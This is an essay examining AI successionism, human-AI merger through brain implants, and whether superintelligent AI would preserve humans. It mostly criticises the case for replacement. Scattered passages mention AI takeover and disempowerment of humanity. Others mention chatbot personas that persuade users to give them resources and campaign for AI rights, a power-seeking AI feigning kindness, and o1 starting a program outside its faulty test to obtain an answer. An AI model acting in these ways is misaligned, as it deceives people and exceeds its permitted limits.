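Shiller's move from avoiding harm to providing benefits is weaker than he suggests. Someone can believe that we owe future generations decent lives without believing that we must create the happiest beings possible. On this view, a couple who expect to have a happy child do nothing wrong by not having a different, happier one. Ruining the climate would still be wrong, because it would leave many people without decent lives, but nobody would have a duty to replace humanity. Shiller objects that benefits must count for something, since most policies do some good and some harm in the far future, but benefits can count without everyone having to maximise them.

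His argument also depends on scarcity, since humans are in the way only if they use resources that the machines need. That might be true on one planet, but the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Machines living in space could leave the whole Earth to humans and give up almost none of that light. Someone determined to maximise well-being would still want the last fraction, but Shiller's principle doesn't require taking it, because the principle applies only where the improvement would be great.

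Shiller's proposal also has a practical problem. Because it relies on consent and rules out force, it is unlikely ever to end the species. Nearly everyone would have to agree to it for generations, including communities that regard having children as a religious duty. If 1 per cent of today's 8 billion people went on having families, and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 8 billion people again in about 460 years.

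### Loyalty to humans

Shiller invites sceptics to say what they would reject. They might claim that human value is irreplaceable, but he can't see what would make it so, other than mere naturalness. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered one answer, arguing that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing they already have, even when they could exchange it for something somewhat better. Few parents, for example, would swap their child for a slightly happier one. Cohen's reason was that caring about a thing is different from caring about the amount of value in the world.

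Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, gave a more direct defence of humans in "The Human Prejudice", which was published in 2006, after his death. He thought it was a mistake to look for some quality that makes humans important to the universe, because the universe has no point of view and so nothing, including machines, is important to it. Humans are important to one another, and Williams saw nothing irrational in acting on this. He imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who came to rule the Earth and decided, after careful study, that it would be better to remove humanity. He wrote that "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left to ask.

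A racist might say the same about race. Williams replied that racists rarely offer membership of a race as their whole reason. Instead, they falsely claim that other people are stupid or dangerous. By contrast, nearly everyone accepts "it's a human being" as a reason without further explanation. Someone who jumps into a river to save a stranger doesn't need to know whether the stranger is clever or creative.

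Williams's argument doesn't justify everything people might do for their own kind. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not starve the neighbours' children. Similarly, loyalty to humans wouldn't excuse cruelty to conscious machines. A conscious AI could have an equally good reason to be loyal to other AIs, so Williams gives no neutral verdict on which side should win, but he does explain why people needn't help AIs replace them.

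People now alive have a simpler claim, because they have lives, plans and families that hardly any of them have agreed to give up. Shiller's principle allows for this, since it applies only when existing people would lose comparatively little. His argument would not excuse a superintelligence that killed 8 billion people to take their resources. It supports only the modest claim that some future form of succession might be desirable. Kulveit observes that successionists often defend this modest claim and then treat it as support for whatever form of succession is likely to happen if nobody intervenes.

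### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts a podcast called The Trajectory, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He emphasises two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for a system's ability to keep producing and renewing itself, and Faggella extends it to the continual growth of new powers.

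In a post quoted by Kulveit, he says the alternative, "dumb apes forever," would be a bad ending for life on Earth. But he doesn't welcome every machine that might take over. When Wright (2026) interviewed him that January, they also discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. Some of his guests share his general view. According to Faggella in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, believes humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence.

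The condition in that title is hard to check because scientists have no accepted test for consciousness in machines. A language model trained on millions of descriptions of feelings can write new ones whether or not it feels anything.

Since a conscious being can still be cruel, Faggella would also need a condition about what the successor values. That condition would be even harder to check, because an AI that wanted power would have good reason to seem kind. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though few people would want that model to run the future.

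Someone who cares only about expected value might accept these risks. Suppose a machine civilization would be 20 times as good as a human one if the machines were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. Replacing humanity would then raise the expected value as long as the chance of consciousness was above 1 in 20. But this calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a century of research into machine consciousness would use up one ten-millionth of the time available. A successionist who wants the best long-run future should therefore be in no hurry, because a mistake would lose far more value than the delay.

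In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a more cautious handover. AIs would make most high-stakes decisions, but only after people had made sure that the AIs were aligned, coherent and well tested. This would end human control without ending human lives. The AIs would also revise their values through philosophical reflection, which might correct human mistakes but would make their eventual values hard to predict. Kulveit would delay any handover longer, because he thinks people could still become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before making such a decision.

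### Land and human self-importance

In 1994, while teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick, Nick Land declared in "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", but he doesn't argue that machines deserve the future.

"Meltdown" mixes philosophy and science fiction. It describes a world controlled by technocapital, which Andreessen later said works for us. Competition makes companies and states automate, automation makes competition fiercer, and human decisions matter less with each round. In another essay from the same period, Land described capitalism as an artificial intelligence that invades from the future and builds itself out of its enemy's resources. By "human" he means both *Homo sapiens* and people's picture of themselves as free individuals who make history, so creatures with human bodies could survive without being human in his full sense.

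Land's sentence is a prediction, not advice. Advice is useful only to people who could act differently, and Land doubts that humans control what is happening to them. He is attacking their belief in their own importance, which would include a successionist's belief that the machines need human help. Yet he writes about the end of humanity with evident relish, and in later blog posts he treated intelligence that pursues its own growth as superior to intelligence that serves a human goal. Even so, he offers this as a view of where intelligence is heading and has no programme for people to carry out.

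The philosopher Vincent Lê writes in *The No-Human Future* that accelerationists who dream of technology lifting humanity close to paradise "have it wrong". This is a convincing criticism of how they use Land. A process that leaves nothing human behind can't improve human life, so e/acc's more hopeful members have kept Land's account of the process but changed its outcome. The criticism applies less well to Verdon, who doesn't promise that humans will stay as they are or even survive. But by starting a movement to help the process along, he gives human choices an importance that Land denies them.

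Some evidence also counts against Land's description. Technocapital still depends on people to mine ore, enforce contracts and repair power lines. In 2020 governments shut down much of the world economy within weeks to slow the spread of a virus, which they could hardly have done if human decisions no longer mattered. The world's population has also grown by about two and a half billion since Land wrote "Meltdown", although he gave no date for his prediction about the near future.

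AI may end up running the economy, as he predicts. But this loss of power would not show that people's lives matter less, since a sick child's death matters even though she controls almost nothing.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit tries to explain why successionism attracts people. He says he considers it false and dangerous, but he does not argue the point. He draws on memetics, the study of how ideas spread. He thinks ideas often spread because they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

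People who build AI have plenty of this discomfort. Most know the argument that they may be endangering everyone, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They have learned to associate technology with progress, and they don't want to be on the wrong side of history. The thought of becoming obsolete also makes them sad. Successionism removes all of these tensions by presenting the builder as a hero, the outcome as inevitable and the future as good. Kulveit thinks people assemble it from ideas that are already popular, such as guilt about how humans treat nature and the belief that moral progress means caring about more kinds of beings. He adds that chatbots may spread milder versions, since a chatbot that convinces users it is conscious can win their protection.

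If Kulveit is right, the popularity of successionism among AI developers tells us little about whether it is true. Let S be the claim that succession would be good, and B the fact that many developers believe it. How strongly B supports S depends on the ratio

P(B | S) / P(B | not S)

which compares how likely developers would be to believe the claim if it were true with how likely they would be to believe it if it were false. If they believe it because it comforts them, the two probabilities are about the same. The ratio is then about 1, so their belief is not evidence either way. It doesn't count against S, and Shiller's argument is as strong or as weak as it was before.

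One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* pointed out that people could explain away fear of AI the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of that fear's appeal is the feeling of having a secret, high-stakes insight. Kulveit agreed that the spread of this fear is also somewhat strange. But he replied that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find impressive reasons for almost any answer, so they tend to choose one that fits what they already believe. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. This lack of support is a better reason for doubt than the psychology, though showing where each argument fails would be better still.

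Kulveit's explanation works best for people who took up the idea recently. Moravec published *Mind Children* decades before the present race to build superintelligence, so he can't have been trying to justify taking part in it. Kulveit also expects the tension to be strongest among those closest to advanced AI. Researchers could test this by asking AI developers and other engineers the same questions about replacement.

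The evidence about developers' attitudes is mostly anecdotal. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the industry, but a few striking examples can't show how common the view is. Surveys of AI researchers have usually asked for forecasts instead. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about AI's long-term effects. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and the median answer was 5 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the researchers would welcome or dread the outcome.

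In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments on how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States regarded human extinction. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction. But when they compared a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people with one that killed everyone, most did not find extinction uniquely bad. More participants saw it that way when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, or when they learned that humanity would otherwise have had a wonderful future.

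The participants seem to have thought first of the people who would die, and to have cared about the lost future once they were no longer thinking about those deaths. The study didn't test whether they thought happy, conscious machines would make up for the loss. Answers would depend heavily on how the question was worded, because someone who might accept Shiller's slow, voluntary replacement could still be appalled by a takeover that killed everyone.

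## Merging with AI as a way for humans to continue

Merging human minds with AI, through brain-computer interfaces, biological enhancement or uploading, would let people become the best minds of the future themselves. Under succession, even a slow and gentle one, they would have to accept that those minds will belong to someone else. Merger attracts accelerationists who agree on little else. If it worked, there would be no separate successor, and nobody would need to slow AI down, because every gain in machine intelligence would also make the people connected to it more capable. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues for merger as a way to keep control, saying it is hard to imagine humans keeping their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

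Merger also gives engineers something to build. Buterin complains that the safety movement mainly tells AI developers to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes, which is a more popular message. He thinks developers would respond better if they were offered profitable work on machines that strengthen human thinking.

### Buterin, Musk and Altman

Buterin's sequence begins with ordinary software. Most image generators in 2023 took one instruction from a person and did the rest, but he would prefer tools that let the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. Brain-computer interfaces come next, and he expects them to cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Meanwhile, biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself. Uploading would combine the two approaches and let people protect themselves by making backups.

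Buterin doesn't think people could stay as they are and give orders to a superintelligence, as the crew does with the computer in *Star Trek*. He compares a superintelligence under human command to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, the adult could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting him free. Buterin admits that the later stages of his plan are strange and irreversible, and that they may favour the powerful. Because a brain-computer interface might read and write thoughts, he wants a security-conscious open-source movement to lead the work. He most wants human agency to survive. Living people would survive too if an upload is still the same person, but his plan doesn't require the biological species to survive.

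Elon Musk's main argument for Neuralink, the brain implant company he founded in 2016, is that people need a faster link to computers. At its 2019 launch event, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link would give them the option of going with it. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that for an AI exchanging trillions of bits a second, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. He hopes a faster link will preserve human influence by keeping AI in step with what humans collectively want.

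In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so he wanted humans and AI on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humans might turn out to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

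Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These are odd examples for a hopeful theory, since they describe people losing control. He also counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as a possible way to merge, but such a friendship would not stop a chatbot from taking the person's job. In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) points out another gap, that Altman's theory "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

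Altman has since sounded calmer. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his 2017 essay, in which he wrote that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants. He therefore expects descendants of some kind to last, and he seems to hope that he will too. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that he has signed up with a start-up called Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading.

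In January 2026 Altman and five others announced Merge Labs, a company that had raised $252 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says OpenAI is one of the investors and Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The founders want to avoid implants in brain tissue and are thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

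Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes the company's plan to detect brain activity with ultrasound. An electrode detects only the neurons close to it, whereas ultrasound can reach almost the whole brain. Ultrasound can distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but a cube of human cortex that size holds dozens of neurons. The company therefore hopes to put proteins into neurons that would make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. This would probably require gene therapy, and no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, one of the founders, considers such a device as important as artificial general intelligence because it would make that intelligence meaningful to people.

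Verdon is less committed to merger than any of these three. He expects people to prosper by augmenting themselves with AI, but merger is only one of the futures he foresees, and he doesn't ask that any particular part of a merged person stay human.

### What implants could do by 2026

*The Merge*, Vance's LIFE magazine article with the same title as Altman's essay, describes how Noland Arbaugh became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016. A surgeon removed a small disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking. The implant only records signals, and software outside his head interprets them, although Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

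Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 by late January 2026, according to Reuters. That November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start LINK, a trial for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The company called it the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. Neuralink also said it had worked with more than 30 participants. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stressed that the implant remains experimental and that the company had not said how many people would take part or how long the trial would run.

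Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of place after the operation. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own publications, reports that Neuralink then changed its procedure and got a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company also says the device has caused no serious harm. Brain signals also drift, so users have to keep recalibrating the software. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink used 50,000 hours of recordings to train a system that copes with this drift. Some users now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

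The longest record of everyday use comes from the University of California, Davis, where a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in a speech area of Casey Harrell's brain in 2023. Harrell has ALS, and few people could understand his speech. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and produced almost 2 million words. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes him working full time without researchers present.

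For comparison, Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed by trying to move his fingers, with a word error rate of 1.6 per cent. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives figures from a 2017 Stanford trial. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the typical mouse speed for people without paralysis.

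The table converts words into bits by assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. One bit per character is a common estimate for English text because so many letters are predictable.

| Activity | Reported rate | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three participants at Stanford, 2017 | 3.7 bits per second | 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Typing by attempted finger movement | 22 words per minute | 1.8 | Scientific American |
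| Neuralink typing with ten imagined fingers | up to 40 words per minute | 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 words per minute | 4.7 | UC Davis Health |
| Neuralink's cursor record, 2026 | 11.32 bits per second | 11.3 | Chip.pl |
| Ordinary mouse, used by hand | 8 to 10 bits per second | 8 to 10 | Tesla North |

The cursor figures are not strictly comparable with the word figures. Researchers usually work out a cursor rate as

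B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t

where N is the number of targets on the screen, C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. With 900 targets, each correct selection is worth almost 10 bits, so a person who hit slightly more than one a second without mistakes would match Neuralink's record. Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks, and that the record comes from the company itself.

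### Ten bits a second

These results have changed the lives of people who could not speak or use a computer. They are less encouraging for Musk's argument, because the best implant has only just matched a hand-operated mouse.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated how much information people express in skilled behaviour. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters or about 10 bits a second. They found rates of the same order for speech, fast computer games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly everything before it acts. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

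If people can only think at roughly 10 bits a second, a faster connection to a computer will not help. Musk expected Neuralink to beat the existing record "by orders of magnitude", but an implant can't transmit decisions that its user hasn't made yet. Neuralink's record is slightly above 10 bits a second, which doesn't refute such a rough estimate, though a human user reaching 1,000 bits a second would refute it.

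Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant. A poster from Paradromics (2026) shows that the figures come from two sheep, which averaged about 202 and 230 bits a second. The company played sounds to the sheep and measured how well it could identify each sound from their brain activity. The result shows that electrodes can carry far more than 10 bits a second, but it is compatible with Zheng and Meister's explanation because the sheep were hearing sounds, not making decisions.

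Supporters of merger could answer that implants will also send information into the brain. That may help blind people greatly, but sighted people already receive far more information than they can use. Supporters could also answer that an AI can do a lot with a short instruction. According to Tesla Mag, in October 2026 engineers let a Neuralink patient think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an AI agent called Grok then carried out on his computer. This is valuable to a man who has lost his speech, but people who can speak could give the same instruction aloud. In both cases, the AI has to work out most of what the person wants.

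An implant might also detect things that people haven't put into words, such as a feeling that a plan is wrong, which could help an AI serve them better. But this would inform the AI without making the person any quicker, and it is the kind of mind-reading that worries Buterin.

Ten bits are enough to choose one option out of 1,024. At ten bits per second, a person could therefore, in principle, choose from about a thousand options every second and still have little control if the AI had drawn up the list. Buterin's plan avoids this problem only in its later stages, when biology or uploading changes the slow part, the human brain.

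### Can a hybrid keep up?

The history of chess shows how a human-machine partnership can succeed and then lose its purpose. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played another grandmaster in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that let people and machines team up however they liked. Their opponents included grandmasters with machines of their own. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the computer mattered more than the strength of the human or the machine.

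The amateurs did well because they knew when to trust each program and which positions to examine further. Chess programs later became so strong that humans had little left to correct. A grandmaster who overrules one today is much more likely to add a mistake than to remove one. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly every game at the highest level is now a draw. Some players believe they still contribute something, and they may be right, but the results can't confirm it because two near-perfect programs playing alone would also draw.

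The same problem could arise in any competitive work. Suppose an AI works k times as fast as a person, and a fraction h of the work still has to go through a human mind at its normal speed. Compared with a person working alone, the hybrid speeds up by

1 / [h + (1 − h) / k]

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If the AI is 1,000 times as fast and the human does 5 per cent of the work, the hybrid is only about 20 times as fast as a person. A pure AI would be 50 times as fast as the hybrid. To reach even 90 per cent of the pure AI's speed, the hybrid would have to cut the human share to about one part in 9,000.

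The best reply is that chess has a fixed goal, whereas people decide what their work is for. A hybrid could leave the calculations to the machine and that decision to the human, who might need very little time to make it. This would work well if goals were simple and stayed the same. But people often discover what they want by dealing with the details, as they do when having a kitchen built, and a hybrid would have to leave those details to the machine.

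Buterin himself provides the strongest support for the objection. He expects that when civilizations compete, those that leave decisions to machines will do better than any whose people "stubbornly insist on control". He meant this as a criticism of giving orders to AI, but it applies just as well to a hybrid whose human part slows it down. An uploaded mind might avoid this problem by running much faster than a brain, but it would still compete with minds that engineers had designed specifically for the work, without human traits irrelevant to it.

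A hybrid could survive alongside faster minds if something stopped them from destroying it. Laws could require human approval for important decisions, or governments could hold back pure AI until people had caught up. But merger would then no longer allow progress at full speed, which was much of its appeal. Buterin can accept this because he is already willing to consider a pause, and Altman's essay called for worldwide coordination. It is a bigger problem for Verdon, who opposes such restraint.

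Timing makes the difficulty worse. Merge Labs is planning on a timescale of decades, while Blania says he turned to brain interfaces because very capable AI might arrive soon. If it arrives in a few years, people will have no whole-brain interface to merge through.

### Copies and gradual replacement

Uploading raises serious doubt about whether the person survives, while a brain implant does not, because it leaves the brain in place. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci in the 2025 article as saying that anyone who pressed the upload button would be committing an expensive form of suicide. Thiel expressed a similar doubt to Ross Douthat, saying "I'd rather have my body" and that he didn't want to be only a computer program that simulated him.

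Torres argues that nobody could upload herself, because a self, unlike a program, can't be duplicated. An engineer could make two uploads of the same woman and run one in France and the other in China. If each were the original woman, they would have to be the same person as each other. But one person can't be in France and China at once, or be both alive and dead if someone deletes one of the copies.

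The argument shows that the two uploads can't both be her, but not that a single upload would be someone else. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that what matters is whether someone in the future has a person's memories, character and plans, not whether they are the same person. Two future people could meet that condition. This view may be consoling, but it is hard to believe in practice. Few people would agree to die after a painless scan because a technician told them their upload was doing well.

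Gradual replacement seems less alarming. Hans Moravec imagined a surgeon who replaces a patient's brain piece by piece while he stays awake. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a machine that replaced a million of them a second would finish in a day. The patient would notice no gap, and there would never be two of him. It is hard to say which replacement would kill him, since losing one neuron doesn't kill anybody.

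Replacing a brain's neurons gradually could still destroy the person, because a series of harmless steps can add up to a loss. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but eventually the heap is gone. A surgeon who replaced a man's neurons could also keep the old ones and reassemble them, and the resulting man would have a strong claim to be the original. Gradual replacement is safer than scanning if a person is a continuous process, such as an unbroken stream of experience. But if a person is a living animal, gradual replacement would still kill the person, but more slowly.

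Buterin describes uploading as the ultimate protection from physical harm, because people would only need to keep backups. But restoring a backup after a death is copying, even if the person was originally uploaded gradually. Someone who accepts gradual replacement but rejects copying as a way to survive would get no protection from the backup. Altman's arrangement with Nectome has the same weakness, since his brain would have stopped working long before anyone scanned it.

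No experiment can show whether a person survives being copied, because a perfect copy would sincerely report that it had survived. A cautious person would therefore stop at implants and biological improvements, but their brain would still be much slower than the machines they are supposed to keep up with.

### Becoming posthuman or giving way to it

Torres objects to merger even if it works, because people who became something else would no longer be members of the human species. Torres distinguishes posthumans who would be transformed versions of existing people from machines that engineers would build from scratch. People who want the first often object strongly to the second. Torres thinks Altman, for example, doesn't appear to be a successionist. But in Torres's view, what either group wants would end humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* also argues that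 humanity would disappear completely in the future Altman considers good.

The natural answer is that a living person who chooses to change does not lose what a person displaced by a machine loses. If everyone alive gradually and willingly became posthuman, the species would end without anyone being killed. Someone who values the species for its own sake would still regret this, as people regret the death of a language whose last speakers have happily switched to another. But using "extinction" for both cases hides the difference between this kind of loss and the killing of 8 billion people.

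Torres has a stronger argument about people who refuse to merge with AI. Some transhumanists say that posthumans and ordinary humans could live side by side. Torres finds this implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use land and energy that posthumans wanted. If Torres is right, anyone who helps create posthumans is helping to end humanity, even if they don't intend to.

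That conclusion requires posthumans to care only about what is useful to them. Separate machines might be like that, but posthumans who began as ordinary people would at least start with human memories, and many would have parents or friends who had stayed as they were. They would presumably still love those people, which gives the first generation a reason to protect ordinary humans that a machine built from scratch might lack. The reason would weaken in later generations, who would know ordinary humans only as distant relations, if at all. Torres also writes as if wanting posthumans and wanting ordinary humans to disappear were nearly the same, yet concedes that Dario Amodei, one of Torres's examples, would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

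One weakness of the answer from voluntary change is that the choice might not be free. If merged people did every job better, those who refused would have to give up most paid work. Others might want to merge but be unable to afford it. Core Memory estimates that the gene therapy Merge Labs seems to need would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars per adult. At $200,000 each, treating 8 billion people would cost $1,600 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Sumner Norman, another founder of Merge Labs, says that the technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones "if people want them". But parents who changed their own genes or uploaded themselves would also be deciding for their children, who would start life as posthumans. Their descendants a few generations later would be posthuman without having chosen it or been forced into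 it.

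## Humans kept by AI as pets, dependants or owners

People who refuse to merge with AI, or can't afford to, might still live comfortably in a world run by machines. For his 2023 essay, Buterin asked people which depiction of a future with superintelligence they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, a galactic civilization in Iain M. Banks's novels. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman name Banks as a favourite, as Boucher and McAvan note in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026).

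### Life in the Culture

In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks imagines a civilization of thirty trillion people who never go hungry and can switch off pain at will. Machines do all the necessary work, so human labour is more like a hobby. Most people choose to die after about 400 years, though they could live indefinitely. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and the enormous artificial worlds where most citizens live.

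Buterin thinks the humans in the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional utopia, are pets. AIs called Minds make every important decision, and human characters who seem to be doing something serious usually turn out to be working for a Mind. He quotes the critic Gavin Leech, who points out that a machine could do almost anything a citizen does, and do it better. A climber who wants real danger has to order the Mind not to catch her. Buterin asked ChatGPT why the Minds give humans any jobs at all, and found its answers underwhelming.

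"Pet" doesn't quite describe a person in the Culture. A dog's owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies, whereas people in the Culture decide these things for themselves and can leave. In daily life they are freer than anyone alive today, but only because the Minds let them be. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Banks thought that a planned economy needed the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of its citizens in choosing its goals. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, also interprets the novels as showing that the Minds govern. If they do, the Culture doesn't meet Banks's requirement.

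Many people might not mind depending on AI. Leech remarks that few humans need to feel needed so badly that they would give up comfort for it. Musk, in a discussion transcribed on Language Log, expects jobs to become optional and calls Banks's novels probably the best picture of a future with AI. Most people already have almost no influence over the direction of civilization, and they build their lives around family, friends and work they enjoy. Banks was less sure that comfort would be enough. He wrote that people "hate to feel useless", and that the citizens in his novels would find pure enjoyment slightly empty without the good works their civilization does for others. But people can feel useful to one another without being useful to the economy, as when a man cooks dinner for his friends even though a restaurant could do it better.

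The case for a comfortable life without power is therefore stronger than Buterin allows, as long as the comfort lasts. One person's share of control over a world of 8 billion people is tiny, so losing it makes almost no difference to that person. But if everyone loses their share at once, Buterin's worry about safety applies again, and people need some other reason to expect good treatment.

### Keeping people out of kindness

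The simplest reason for AI to keep humans would be that it cares about them, either by design or because it comes to care by itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites two computer scientists who favour building in this care. Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Stuart Russell wants machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences but are unsure what those preferences are. Such machines would have a reason to let people correct them.

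Others hope that intelligence will bring kindness. Banks suggests that an AI would find a universe full of copies of itself boring, and would prefer one with other creatures in it. But an AI could be curious about other creatures without caring about them, just as biologists who are fascinated by mice still dissect them. Banks's machines also enjoy experience because earlier machines designed them to. People tell Yudkowsky that superintelligences will love humans as parents love their children, but evolution gave that feeling to animals whose young would otherwise die. An AI has no such history, so its makers would have to build the feeling in.

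### Leaving the Earth a little sunlight

Some accelerationists argue that humans could survive even if AI didn't care about them, because it would give up so little by leaving them alone. Machines could surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave a small gap for the two-billionth of its light that reaches the Earth.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a superintelligence would need a reason to spare Earth's sunlight, even though it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any stranger, but he would also need a reason to do it.

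An accelerationist could answer that many people stop working once they have enough, and that AI might do the same. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies would replace such a system with a more ambitious one, because ambitious systems solve harder problems and earn more. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a program during a security test. A fault in the test kept the program from starting, so o1 found another fault, started the program itself and made it output the answer. This shows that training for persistence can produce it where nobody expected it, though one test of an early model can't show what a superintelligence would want.

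The low-cost argument becomes much better if AI cares about people even slightly. Arnault would probably spend $77 on something he mildly liked. Mohseni's model makes it possible to estimate how much care would be enough. If an AI no longer needs anything from humans, its payoff is

(1 − α) × κ(1 − x) + α × (1 − e^(−sx))

Here x is the share of resources that humans get, and α is how much the AI cares about them, from 0 to 1. κ is how much the AI could achieve for its own goal with all the resources. s is how much use humans can make of theirs, and they need a share of 1/s to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that decides alone will hand over resources until the next bit is worth more to its own goal. It will therefore leave humans at least as well off as before only if

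α / (1 − α) ≥ eκ / s

where e is about 2.72. Suppose humans need a thousandth of the resources, so that s is 1,000. If κ is 1, an α of 0.003 is enough. If κ grows to 1,000, α has to be at least 0.73, and if κ grows to a million, it has to be above 0.999. Mohseni warns that the exact numbers depend on how one measures the two payoffs. The trend depends on his assumption that the AI's appetite for resources never runs out. For an AI that could have enough, slight care and a low price might protect people indefinitely.

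An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not protect the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Growing food would take more, but an AI that wanted humans to exist, and wanted nothing else for them, could keep everyone in a very small part of the Earth and use the rest.

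### Wages and property

Trade would give AI a reason other than kindness to deal with people. Noah Smith has argued that most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Like Andreessen's prediction of a jobs boom, his argument relies on comparative advantage, which implies some gain from trade but doesn't guarantee a living wage.

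Suppose a machine costs $1 an hour and translates 1,000 pages in that time, while a person translates one. Nobody will pay the person more than the machine's price of $0.001 a page, so the person can earn at most $0.001 an hour.

Sixteen hours of translating would earn a person 1.6 cents. The person's body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost 24 cents at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The wage would therefore not pay for the energy in the person's food, even if turning electricity into bread cost nothing. Smith accepts an exception of this kind. He says that if energy can produce more computing power, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

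Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage also applied to horses but didn't save them when cars arrived. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

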